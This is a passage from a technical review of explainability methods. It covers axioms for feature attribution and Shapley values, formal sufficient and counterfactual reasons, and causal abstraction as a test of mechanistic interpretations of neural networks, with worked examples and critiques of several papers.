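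The known answers also depend on how a correct attribution is defined. Lee and colleagues calculated the correct attributions by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, so someone who prefers another baseline could reject those answers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that some earlier benchmarks for tabular data give only one importance score per feature for the whole model, so they cannot be used to check an explanation of a single prediction.

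Attribution methods can also be tested on grammar, where the right answer is known. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used about 29,000 natural sentences to test whether methods could find the subject behind a model's choice of verb. Three of the methods split the model's output into contributions that add up to it, apart from constants inside the network. On a Llama model, the best of these three, AttnLRP, ranked the subject among its top two tokens 88% of the time, compared with 28% for plain gradients and 24% for random scores.

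This is some evidence for a property like completeness, but the advantage was uneven. Plain gradients tied with AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model, at 78%, and a different method did best on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results varied between model families. All three methods work through the network's internal layers, so, like DeepLIFT, they need not satisfy implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms, but Arras and colleagues left it out, partly because users have no criterion for choosing its baseline when they don't have a known answer.

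Arras and colleagues' answer key is limited because it assumes that a model picks the right verb form because of the subject, and it relies on an automatic parser to find the subject. An earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence. When Arras and colleagues corrected this, one method's score on GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

The same method can do well or badly depending on the question. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies attribution to the internal features of a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differ by a small edit. When the edit inserted something, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the edit removed something, they scored 0.52 or less, although they satisfied the same axioms in both cases. A simpler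 method that used only the weights of a classifier trained on the internal features scored 0.61 on insertions and 0.50 on removals.

Shapley values can also be part of a method that works well. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used them to find which parts of a supplied text supported particular words in a language model's answer, such as names and years. The method was 11–23% more accurate than earlier ones on four benchmarks. It combines Shapley values with a system for retrieving similar examples, so we cannot credit the improvement to the axioms alone.

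### Axioms for reliability

One response to these failures is to write new axioms for the behaviour users want. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes that an explanation should stay nearly the same when the input is slightly noisy, redundant features are added, the model is updated slightly or the data shifts mildly. It measures the average change in the explanation, called drift, and converts it to a score of 1/(1 + drift), so an explanation that never changes scores 1. The table shows the drift for a network trained on brain recordings, including drift from one moment to the next.

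| Explanation | Input noise | Redundant features | Passage of time | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| Permutation importance | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.475 | 0.832 |
| Random numbers | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP were much steadier over time than permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records the effect, but they had little or no advantage under noise and redundancy. Random numbers beat both methods in the last two columns, which casts doubt on what those columns measure. Only MCIR, a measure of statistical dependence designed to handle redundant features, had any perfect scores, but the paper notes that its drift is zero "by construction". The paper also reports that SHAP has a drift of −0.29 under model updates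 on a data set of human activity, which is impossible because the paper defines drift as a distance.

The axioms also assume much of what they are supposed to require. The axiom about noise assumes some limit on how fast the explanation changes near the input, and concludes that small changes in the input have a limited effect. That follows from the assumption, and the limit can be arbitrarily large. The axiom about model updates requires the score to approach 1 as drift approaches zero, which the formula 1/(1 + drift) guarantees for every method. The theorem that explanations become perfectly reliable as two features become identical assumes that the method already handles such features consistently.

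The redundancy test conflicts with splitting credit equally between duplicate features, which is a natural way to share it. The test merges two near-identical features into one and compares the remaining feature's attribution before and after the merge. A complete method that splits credit equally will fail, because the remaining feature receives both shares.

Stability is not always desirable either, because a faithful explanation has to change when retraining makes a model rely on different features. The paper accepts that stability is not sufficient, since a constant explanation gets a perfect score, but still calls it necessary. Its own results give reason to doubt that stability is necessary. The researchers tested usefulness by training a simple model on the features that each explanation ranked highest. The constant explanation's features predicted almost none of the variation in the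 outcome. Those chosen by gradient times input predicted 87% of it, the best result in the comparison, although that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time.

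## Axioms for reasons and counterfactuals

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods return numbers whose meaning depends on a baseline or an average. Some researchers, mostly from logic and automated reasoning, instead define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision, or a set of changes that would reverse it. A computer can check whether such an explanation is correct.

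### Reasons that guarantee a decision

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a small model with three yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. As a lending rule, it could approve anyone with both a job and savings, and anyone with a guarantor. Suppose an applicant has a job but no savings or guarantor, so the model rejects them.

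- A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. It must also be minimal, so removing any value from it breaks the guarantee. The only sufficient reason here is "no savings and no guarantor".
- A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that can reverse the decision when only those features change. There are two here: savings alone, and a guarantor alone.

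Every contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, since otherwise the sufficient reason would still guarantee the decision after the change. Taken together, the contrastive reasons involve the same features as the sufficient reasons, and those features are logically relevant to the decision. The job is irrelevant, because the model would reject this applicant with or without it.

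A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input that has the given values, so finding one requires automated reasoning. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for 3,755 predictions by neural networks, taking about a quarter of a second each on average. But the networks were small, with at most 1,121 trainable parameters. The data sets had 7 to 60 features, and the sufficient reasons contained about 20 on average, which is more than most people could take in.

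### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares logical relevance with exact SHAP scores, so approximation cannot be the cause of any conflict between them. In the paper's main example, four features can each be 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The paper explains the output of 0 when all four features are 0. It treats all 16 inputs as equally likely, so the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP agree.

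The only sufficient reason is that x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0. Changing any one of these three features would change the output, while changing x₁ would not.

| Feature | Logically relevant? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No | 0.1719 |
| x₂ | Yes | −0.1198 |
| x₃ | Yes | −0.1198 |
| x₄ | Yes | −0.1198 |

The scores add up to about −0.1875, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 3/16, as completeness requires. The irrelevant feature, x₁, scores highest because it is 0 in all three inputs that produce a 1. Learning that x₁ is 0 therefore doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. Learning x₁ makes no difference once the other three values are known, but the Shapley value also counts coalitions in which some of those values are missing.

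Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature got a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs, for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature got the largest score of all for at least one input. As a share of inputs, the figures are about 10% and 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions where an irrelevant feature gets the largest score exist for any number of features that is four or more.

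### What the counterexamples prove

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". Their example proves that two definitions of importance conflict. To show that SHAP is at fault, they also need the premise that a feature should score zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant. Later papers from the same group build this premise into their terminology by calling scores "misleading" whenever they violate it.

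The premise is stronger than the dummy axiom, which requires a zero score only for a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. In the example, x₁ changes the value of some coalitions. By Shapley's uniqueness theorem, anyone who accepts his four axioms and values coalitions by average output must give x₁ a score of 0.1719.

Marques-Silva and Huang defend the premise on grounds of simplicity, since a rule can guarantee the prediction without mentioning x₁. They also quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which said that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would receive a contribution of zero. Many readers would take that to include x₁, so this is a fair criticism of how researchers have described the method.

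Logical relevance can mislead people too. If the rejected applicant hears that the job is irrelevant, they might give it up while building up savings, and the model would reject them again. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this by listing the values that must stay the same alongside the ones to change. Here, their explanation is to change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, so it includes x₁ even though the logical definition counts it as irrelevant. Similarly, in the four-feature model, switching on x₂ changes the output only if x₁ stays at 0.

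A second example is harder for defenders of SHAP to dismiss. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) considers a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. At the input (1, 1), the average output is 3/4 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x₁ fixed, and 5/4 with only x₂ fixed. Fixing x₁ before x₂ raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it after x₂ lowers the average by 1/4, so the SHAP score for x₁ is 0. The score for x₂ is 1/4.

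Yet x₁ guarantees the output on its own, and changing x₂ alone has no effect. Anyone who used these scores to decide which feature to change would pick the wrong one. The score for x₁ is exactly zero only by coincidence. Replacing 3/2 with 1.6 would make it about −0.04, but x₂ would still have the larger score, at 0.26.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) had anticipated the objection that these results concern only one version of SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with a similar two-feature example for baseline SHAP, where the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1.

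For numerical outputs, however, logical relevance depends on how large a change has to be to count. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as similar if they differ by at most 0.5. With that tolerance, 3/2 is similar to 1, so x₂ = 1 also guarantees a similar output. This makes x₂ relevant, which contradicts their analysis, so the example works only with a smaller tolerance. The tolerance has to be chosen, like the baseline in SHAP.

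### Keeping the Shapley value and changing the game

Létoffé and colleagues do not blame the Shapley value for these results. They blame the value function, and they replace the average output with a test:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same (or a similar) output, and 0 otherwise.

The Shapley value then divides 1 among the features. In the four-feature model, a coalition is worth 1 only if it contains x₂, x₃ and x₄, so each of these gets 1/3 and x₁ gets 0. In the two-feature model, with a tolerance below 0.5, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

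With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant. Fixing more features never removes a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. A feature therefore scores zero only if it never completes a guarantee, and the features that complete one are exactly those in some sufficient reason.

The same kind of game describes a committee in which each coalition of voters either wins or loses. *The Explanation Game* (2025) cites work on voting power as the inspiration, because that work assigns importance to voters who are critical for changing a decision.

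The new scores are also unaffected by which numbers encode a model's classes, because the new value function depends only on whether the class stays the same. If a classifier's four classes are coded 0, 1, 4 and 7, recoding them can change the ordinary SHAP scores without changing any decision. Explaining the probability of a single class would also avoid this problem.

The change has drawbacks. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they no longer show how far a feature moved the output or in which direction. A guarantee also has to hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. If the model outputs the first of the two coins that always match, the new scores are 1 and 0. If only possible inputs count, either coin guarantees the output and each gets 1/2. So the disagreement about being true to the model or to the data returns in the new game.

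Exact calculation is also harder. It is NP-hard even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs, which can make guarantees too easy to obtain. If no other sampled input exactly matches the explained input on any feature, each feature passes the test by itself and all features get equal scores, as happens with conditional SHAP on precisely measured data.

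The 2026 paper compares the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers and zero on images of handwritten digits. The paper concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods, which is too strong given the result for irises. Low overlap shows only that the methods rank features differently, and the case for preferring nuSHAP still depends on the premise about relevance.

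### Nine axioms for counterfactual explanations

Amgoud and Cooper use axioms to find out what kinds of counterfactual explanation are possible. In their framework, an explainer takes a classifier and an input x and returns a collection of explanations, each of which is a set of feature values. The introduction described Novelty and one of their impossibility results. The full list of axioms is:

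| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs in the same class get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that x has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every input in x's class has. |
| Sceptical Validity | If an explanation consists of values that x has, replacing all of them with any other values changes the class. |
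| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that x lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every input with the explanation's values is in a different class from x. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the explanation's values into x changes its class. |

Their running example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
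|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness are easy to satisfy for the beach. Every beach case is hot and no other case is, so "hot" is a suitable explanation. But the two mountain cases, a mild day with a climber and a freezing day with a skier, share no feature value, so Coreness allows only the empty explanation. Non-Triviality rules that out, which leaves no explanation and violates Success.

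Amgoud and Cooper prove that Success is incompatible with each of these seven combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts arise for every input. For example, Feasibility and Weak Validity clash because putting x's own values back into x changes nothing. Others arise only for certain models. Suppose a lender requires both a job and savings, and rejects an applicant who has savings but no job. "A job" does not guarantee approval for everyone, so it fails Strong Validity. "A job and savings" guarantees approval, but the applicant already has savings, so it fails Novelty.

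All seven conflicts involve Success, so each is between always giving an answer and meeting some standard for the answer. An explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms, so counting the axioms a method satisfies is a poor way to judge it.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper also prove representation theorems, which describe all the explainers that satisfy a given set of axioms. They identify five families of explainers, each with its own type of explanation. Their "sufficient reasons" are enough to change the decision, whereas the sufficient reasons at the start of this section guarantee the actual decision.

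| Type of explanation | Defining axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | Beach: "if it were not hot" |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Mild day with a climber: "if it were not mild" |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | Mountain: "if the friend preferred reading" |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | Freezing day with a reader: "if it were hot" |
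| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | Freezing day with a reader: "if the friend preferred skiing" |

The last two examples both change the decision from the cinema to somewhere else. Hot weather guarantees this change whatever the friend likes, while a preference for skiing guarantees it on a freezing day but not on a mild one.

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods return credulous sufficient reasons. A further theorem shows that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible sets of values and returns the top of the ranking, where sets that introduce only new values and change the decision rank above the rest. The methods differ in how they rank, with some using the number of features changed and others a measure of distance. The axioms are compatible with either ranking, and even with one that puts the most drastic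 changes first.

Amgoud and Cooper count three of the five types as new: local necessary reasons, global sufficient reasons and sceptical sufficient reasons. Local necessary reasons have partial precedents, because two earlier methods return them when every feature has only two possible values. Still, the classification showed that researchers had left much of the subject unexplored while they refined ways of measuring distance.

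The scheme can also classify later methods. Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations, such as gaining savings while keeping a job, guarantee a different decision but include values the applicant already has. They satisfy Strong Validity and violate Novelty, which makes them global sufficient reasons. For models built from many decision trees, these explanations required changes to about two features on average and left 58% of the features free to take any value.

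None of the theorems ranks the five families, but a developer can use them to see which guarantees are compatible and what must be given up to get each one. For example, a developer who requires an answer for every input has to give up either Novelty or Strong Validity.

Amgoud and Cooper favour necessary reasons where these exist, citing research showing that people like short explanations. The beach decision, for instance, has one global necessary reason and eight global sufficient reasons. They did not test the five types on users.

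Necessary reasons are also likely to be scarce for features with many possible values. "If your income were not £20,000" is a valid local necessary reason only if every other income would change the decision. A lender that rejects an applicant at £20,000 would normally reject the same applicant at £19,000, so income alone cannot provide a necessary reason. The applicant would also learn more from being told an income that would be enough for approval.

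## Causal abstraction as a definition of mechanistic explanation

Attributions, reasons and counterfactuals mostly describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. They don't specify the steps in between, which can differ even when two networks have identical outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those steps. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and claims that the network carries it out.

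Anyone with a network's weights can follow every multiplication it performs, but that account is far too detailed to understand. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) counts a simpler algorithm as a faithful account of the same process when changing a part of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. This definition gives a condition for a proposed explanation to be true of a network, however the researcher came up with it, whereas the Shapley axioms select a method for producing explanations.

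### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged. Computer programs and neural networks are both causal models in this sense. A network's variables are its inputs, neuron activations and outputs. Researchers can set any of these exactly, which they cannot do with the variables of a brain or an economy.

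A common example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being same or different:

- Two triangles and two squares: yes, because both pairs match.
- A triangle with a square, and another triangle with a square: yes, because neither pair matches.
- Two triangles, and a triangle with a square: no, because only one pair matches.

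The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. S₁ records whether the first pair is the same or different, S₂ does this for the second pair, and the answer is yes if S₁ and S₂ are equal. In the last example, S₁ is "same" and S₂ is "different". If we intervene to set S₁ to "different", the answer changes from no to yes.

### Matching interventions at two levels

The definition comes from work on causal models in general. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of an election in which 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. A simpler model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements alike. The simpler model works if the only interventions are on the advertisements, but forcing one person to vote in favour has no clear counterpart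 in it, because it records only totals. Whether one model summarises another well therefore depends on which interventions matter.

An earlier definition let researchers choose how interventions correspond at the two levels separately from how states correspond. Beckers and Halpern showed that this freedom could link models with significant differences, so in their definition the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. Suppose τ translates states of the detailed model L into states of the simple model H, and ω(i) is the simple version of intervention i. The requirement is

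τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Beckers and Halpern expected a special case, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, and translates each group's values into a value of the corresponding variable. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks, some neurons may belong to no group. The groups and their translations form an alignment.

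### One swap, step by step

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces some activations with those that a source input produces. Setting the activations to arbitrary values instead could put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself.

A small network for the equality task, adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how this works. Let a triangle be 1, a square 2 and a pentagon 3. The network's first layer has four neurons:

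ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The first two neurons add up to d₁, the distance between the numbers in the first pair, and the last two add up to d₂, the distance between the numbers in the second pair. Later layers compute |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂), and the network outputs "no" if the result is positive and "yes" otherwise. The alignment matches the first two neurons with S₁ and the last two with S₂, where two zeros mean "same" and any other values mean "different".

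1. The base input is two triangles, then a triangle and a square. The four neurons are (0, 0, 0, 1), the result is 0.01, and the answer is no.
2. The source input is a square and a triangle, then two triangles. The neurons are (1, 0, 0, 0), the result is again 0.01, and the answer is no.
3. The researcher runs the base input again with the first two neurons from the source. The neurons are now (1, 0, 0, 1), the result is −1.98, and the answer is yes.
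4. The same swap in the algorithm takes S₁ = "different" from the source and keeps S₂ = "different" from the base. The two are equal, so the answer is yes.

The network and the algorithm give the same answer, which neither input produces by itself. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the same swap with a larger network that they also built by hand. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. They confirmed by computer that the network matches the algorithm in every case.

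Correct answers alone would not have established this. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate values. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other is the final answer, computed directly from all four shapes and copied to the output. This circuit is right for every input, but replacing the value for the first pair does not change its output, whereas the same replacement in the algorithm would change the answer.

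Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect at both levels. Lower scores need a baseline. If there are only two shapes, equally common, a random source has the same value of S₁ as the base half the time, and the swap should then change nothing. The copying circuit therefore scores 50% for S₁, although its output never uses that value.

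### Why single neurons were not enough

Early applications of causal abstraction looked for a separate group of neurons for each variable. This required a slow search through possible groups, and it assumed that networks keep their variables apart. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how that assumption can fail in a network with two hidden neurons. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and the neurons are, to two decimal places,

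h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it computes a logical AND. Suppose a researcher matches h₁ with p and h₂ with q. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the swap takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, and predicts "true".

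The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives p and q exactly. If the researcher swaps p in these coordinates and then reapplies the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The first test failed because the researcher used the wrong axes.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation. For each pair of base and source inputs, it rotates the activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network's weights fixed. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) then measures accuracy on swaps not used in training. The original method needs a separate search for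 the number of coordinates per variable, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that specifies where the algorithm's variables are in the activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of these maps, which also sets aside some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

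Geiger and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the equality task. They found no perfect alignment with groups of neurons, but they did find a rotation with an IIA of 100%. They also got 100% for a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differed in a single word. The algorithm's intermediate variable for this task was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

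Further analysis found different representations behind the two perfect scores. In the equality network, the activations that held S₁ did not break down into representations of the individual shapes, so the network had computed the relation. In the language model, the apparent representation of the relation between the two words was a representation of the words themselves. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test gave a perfect score even though the model had not computed the relation by that point.

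It is harder to decide how much freedom to allow the alignment map. In the copying circuit, S₂ seems to be missing, but an invertible function can recover it by comparing the two intermediate values. When a researcher swaps S₁ in these new coordinates, the function also resets the final answer to what the algorithm predicts. The circuit now passes the test, but the alignment map does the comparison that the circuit was supposed to do. Geiger and colleagues ask whether such a circuit implements the algorithm, and make their definition relative to a suitable class of maps. Most work on language models assumes linear maps, such as rotations. Small networks trained to repeat sequences can store them non-linearly, but as of 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model.

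### Four axioms for every step

IIA compares only the final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check the states in between. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a technique that analyses a computer program by running a simplified version of it. An analyst divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and supplies two kinds of translation:

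- An abstraction function, α, turns the network's activations after a step into the terms of the algorithm, such as a list of symbols.
- A concretization function, γ, turns the algorithm's symbols back into activations that the rest of the network can use.

Four axioms then give the conditions that must hold at each step for all but a small share ε of inputs. A component is a single step, and a prefix is everything from the start up to that step.

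| Axiom | What the analyst runs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | One step of the algorithm, starting from the network's translated state | The network's next state, translated |
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm from the beginning up to that step | The network's state at that point, translated |
| Component replaceability | The network, with one step replaced by the algorithm's | The network's usual output |
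| Prefix replaceability | The network, with every step so far replaced by the algorithm's | The network's usual output |

For example, prefix equivalence at step i requires

Pr[αᵢ(network's state after i steps) = algorithm's state after i steps] ≥ 1 − ε,

for inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. Analysts can estimate ε by counting failures on a test set.

A prefix can fail even if every component passes, because the component tests start each step of the algorithm from the network's own state. They therefore don't test what happens when a step receives the algorithm's earlier mistakes. If each step is wrong for 1% of inputs, the mistakes could affect every input after 100 steps. Even if mistakes at different steps are independent, about 63% of inputs would be affected by at least one. To derive a bound of this kind for replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues had to assume that every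 step of the network is reversible and that γ exactly undoes α.

### A network that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten clauses such as "A or not B", with up to five variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The network was right 99.76% of the time. After studying its attention patterns and neurons, they proposed that it works in three steps:

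1. The first block of the network reads the symbols as a list of clauses.
2. In the second block, 34 neurons test the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true and false, with each neuron responding to particular assignments.
3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

The table gives the error rates, which are upper limits from a 95% confidence interval.

| Axiom | Reading clauses | Testing assignments | Final answer |
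|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |

For 18.2% of formulas, the algorithm mispredicted at least one of the 34 neurons. This rarely affected the answer, because one active neuron is enough and several respond to the same formula. Errors can therefore shrink as well as grow from one step to the next, so analysts have to measure the error of each prefix directly.

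Palumbo and colleagues damaged the algorithm's first step to show what the component axioms miss. They replaced each clause with a random clause 1% of the time. The component error rates for the later steps did not change, but the prefix error rate for the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

The paper also compares two descriptions of the neurons. The results above use small decision trees, which can include conditions such as "active if this assignment works and that one does not". A simpler description only lists assignments that activate each neuron. It was wrong about the neurons for more formulas than the trees were (30.9% against 18.2%), but putting it into the network changed fewer answers (0.29% against 1.28%). An analyst who looked only at outputs would therefore have preferred the description that was less accurate about the network's internal state. This is the paper's best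 evidence for including the equivalence axioms.

The error rates also depend on choices the axioms leave to the analyst. Palumbo and colleagues treated "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause, which is reasonable, but counting them as different would have raised the first error rate from almost zero to 84.9%. When translating back into activations, they set each active neuron to 2, although α counts a neuron as active from 0.5. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed 24.9% of the answers. The axioms also set no limit on ε. The paper requires all four to hold with the same ε, so the interpretation as a whole has an error rate of 18.2%, and readers have to decide whether that is good enough.

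### Adding numbers around a circle

The other case study examined an existing interpretation of a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues had proposed that the network treats each number as an angle. In their account, it represents the numbers by sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these to get the sine and cosine of the sum, and picks the answer whose angle fits best. Their evidence was similar to what the two component axioms require, but they had not tested anything like the prefix axioms.

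Palumbo and colleagues report that the interpretation satisfies all four axioms with no errors on the test data, which puts the upper limit on ε at about 0.03%. But sines and cosines are continuous, and the equivalence axioms require exact matches, so the result depends on what counts as equal. For the step that adds the angles, they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on the final answer in both the network and the algorithm. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the algorithm's state never matched the network's. They acknowledge that the looser standard limits how well the equivalence axioms can check internal states. The study gives strong evidence that the interpretation predicts the network's answers, but much weaker evidence that the network stores exactly the quantities the interpretation describes.

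### What the axioms leave out

Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms do not require that people can understand the algorithm, and Palumbo and colleagues consider this kind of understanding subjective and dependent on the field. They state two further axioms only informally. These would require that a compiler could turn the algorithm back into a network with the same architecture or even the same weights. They leave both for future work because such axioms are hard to establish.

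The translations can also hide part of the computation. Suppose a network stores 1/x, where x is always positive, but is interpreted as storing x. Each value determines the other, so swapping one between inputs has the same effect as swapping the other, and both accounts get the same IIA. Causal scrubbing, a related test, replaces a network's internal values with values from other inputs that are equivalent under the proposed explanation, and checks whether the network's behaviour is preserved. It cannot distinguish the two accounts either. The four axioms can distinguish them if α and γ must be linear. If any function is allowed, α can compute the reciprocal, and the wrong account satisfies the axioms.

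Redundancy is another problem. If a network keeps two copies of the same information, replacing one with a faulty version may change nothing because the other still works. Detecting the fault requires replacing several parts at once, and the paper's preliminary axiom for this takes too much computation to test.

### Claims that can fail

Despite these gaps, the definitions changed what researchers must do to support a claim about how a network works internally. A researcher who says that a network compares two pairs of shapes must now say where the network keeps each result and predict what will happen after a swap. In the AND example, one alignment fails this test and a better one passes, and researchers can compare the two because the score means the same thing for both. The 2-SAT study similarly compared two descriptions of the same neurons and found what each did better.

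Writing an interpretation in a testable form can also expose gaps in it before anyone runs a test. Palumbo and colleagues considered applying their axioms to a well-known account of how the language model GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence. They did not fully evaluate the account, partly because it is unclear about how the model combines information from several components that do the same job.

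Causal abstraction also gave researchers a common language. Geiger and colleagues use it to describe about a dozen techniques for studying a network's internal parts, including causal scrubbing. They also describe LIME as an approximate abstraction with two variables, an input and an output.

Although researchers share a common language for causal abstraction, Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus on which version suits which situation. They propose a stricter version that requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to its own part of the network, in addition to the usual match between interventions. They leave open how often typical examples would meet this standard. Every version that allows alignment maps also needs some limit on them, because almost any algorithm can pass if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated.

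## Trivial, non-unique and spurious causal abstractions

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm, but the test is only as strict as the limits on the alignment map, which locates the algorithm's variables in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits the test rules out almost nothing. If researchers may use any invertible map, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

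- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own neuron, in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer needs at least one neuron to spare.
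- The network answers every input correctly.

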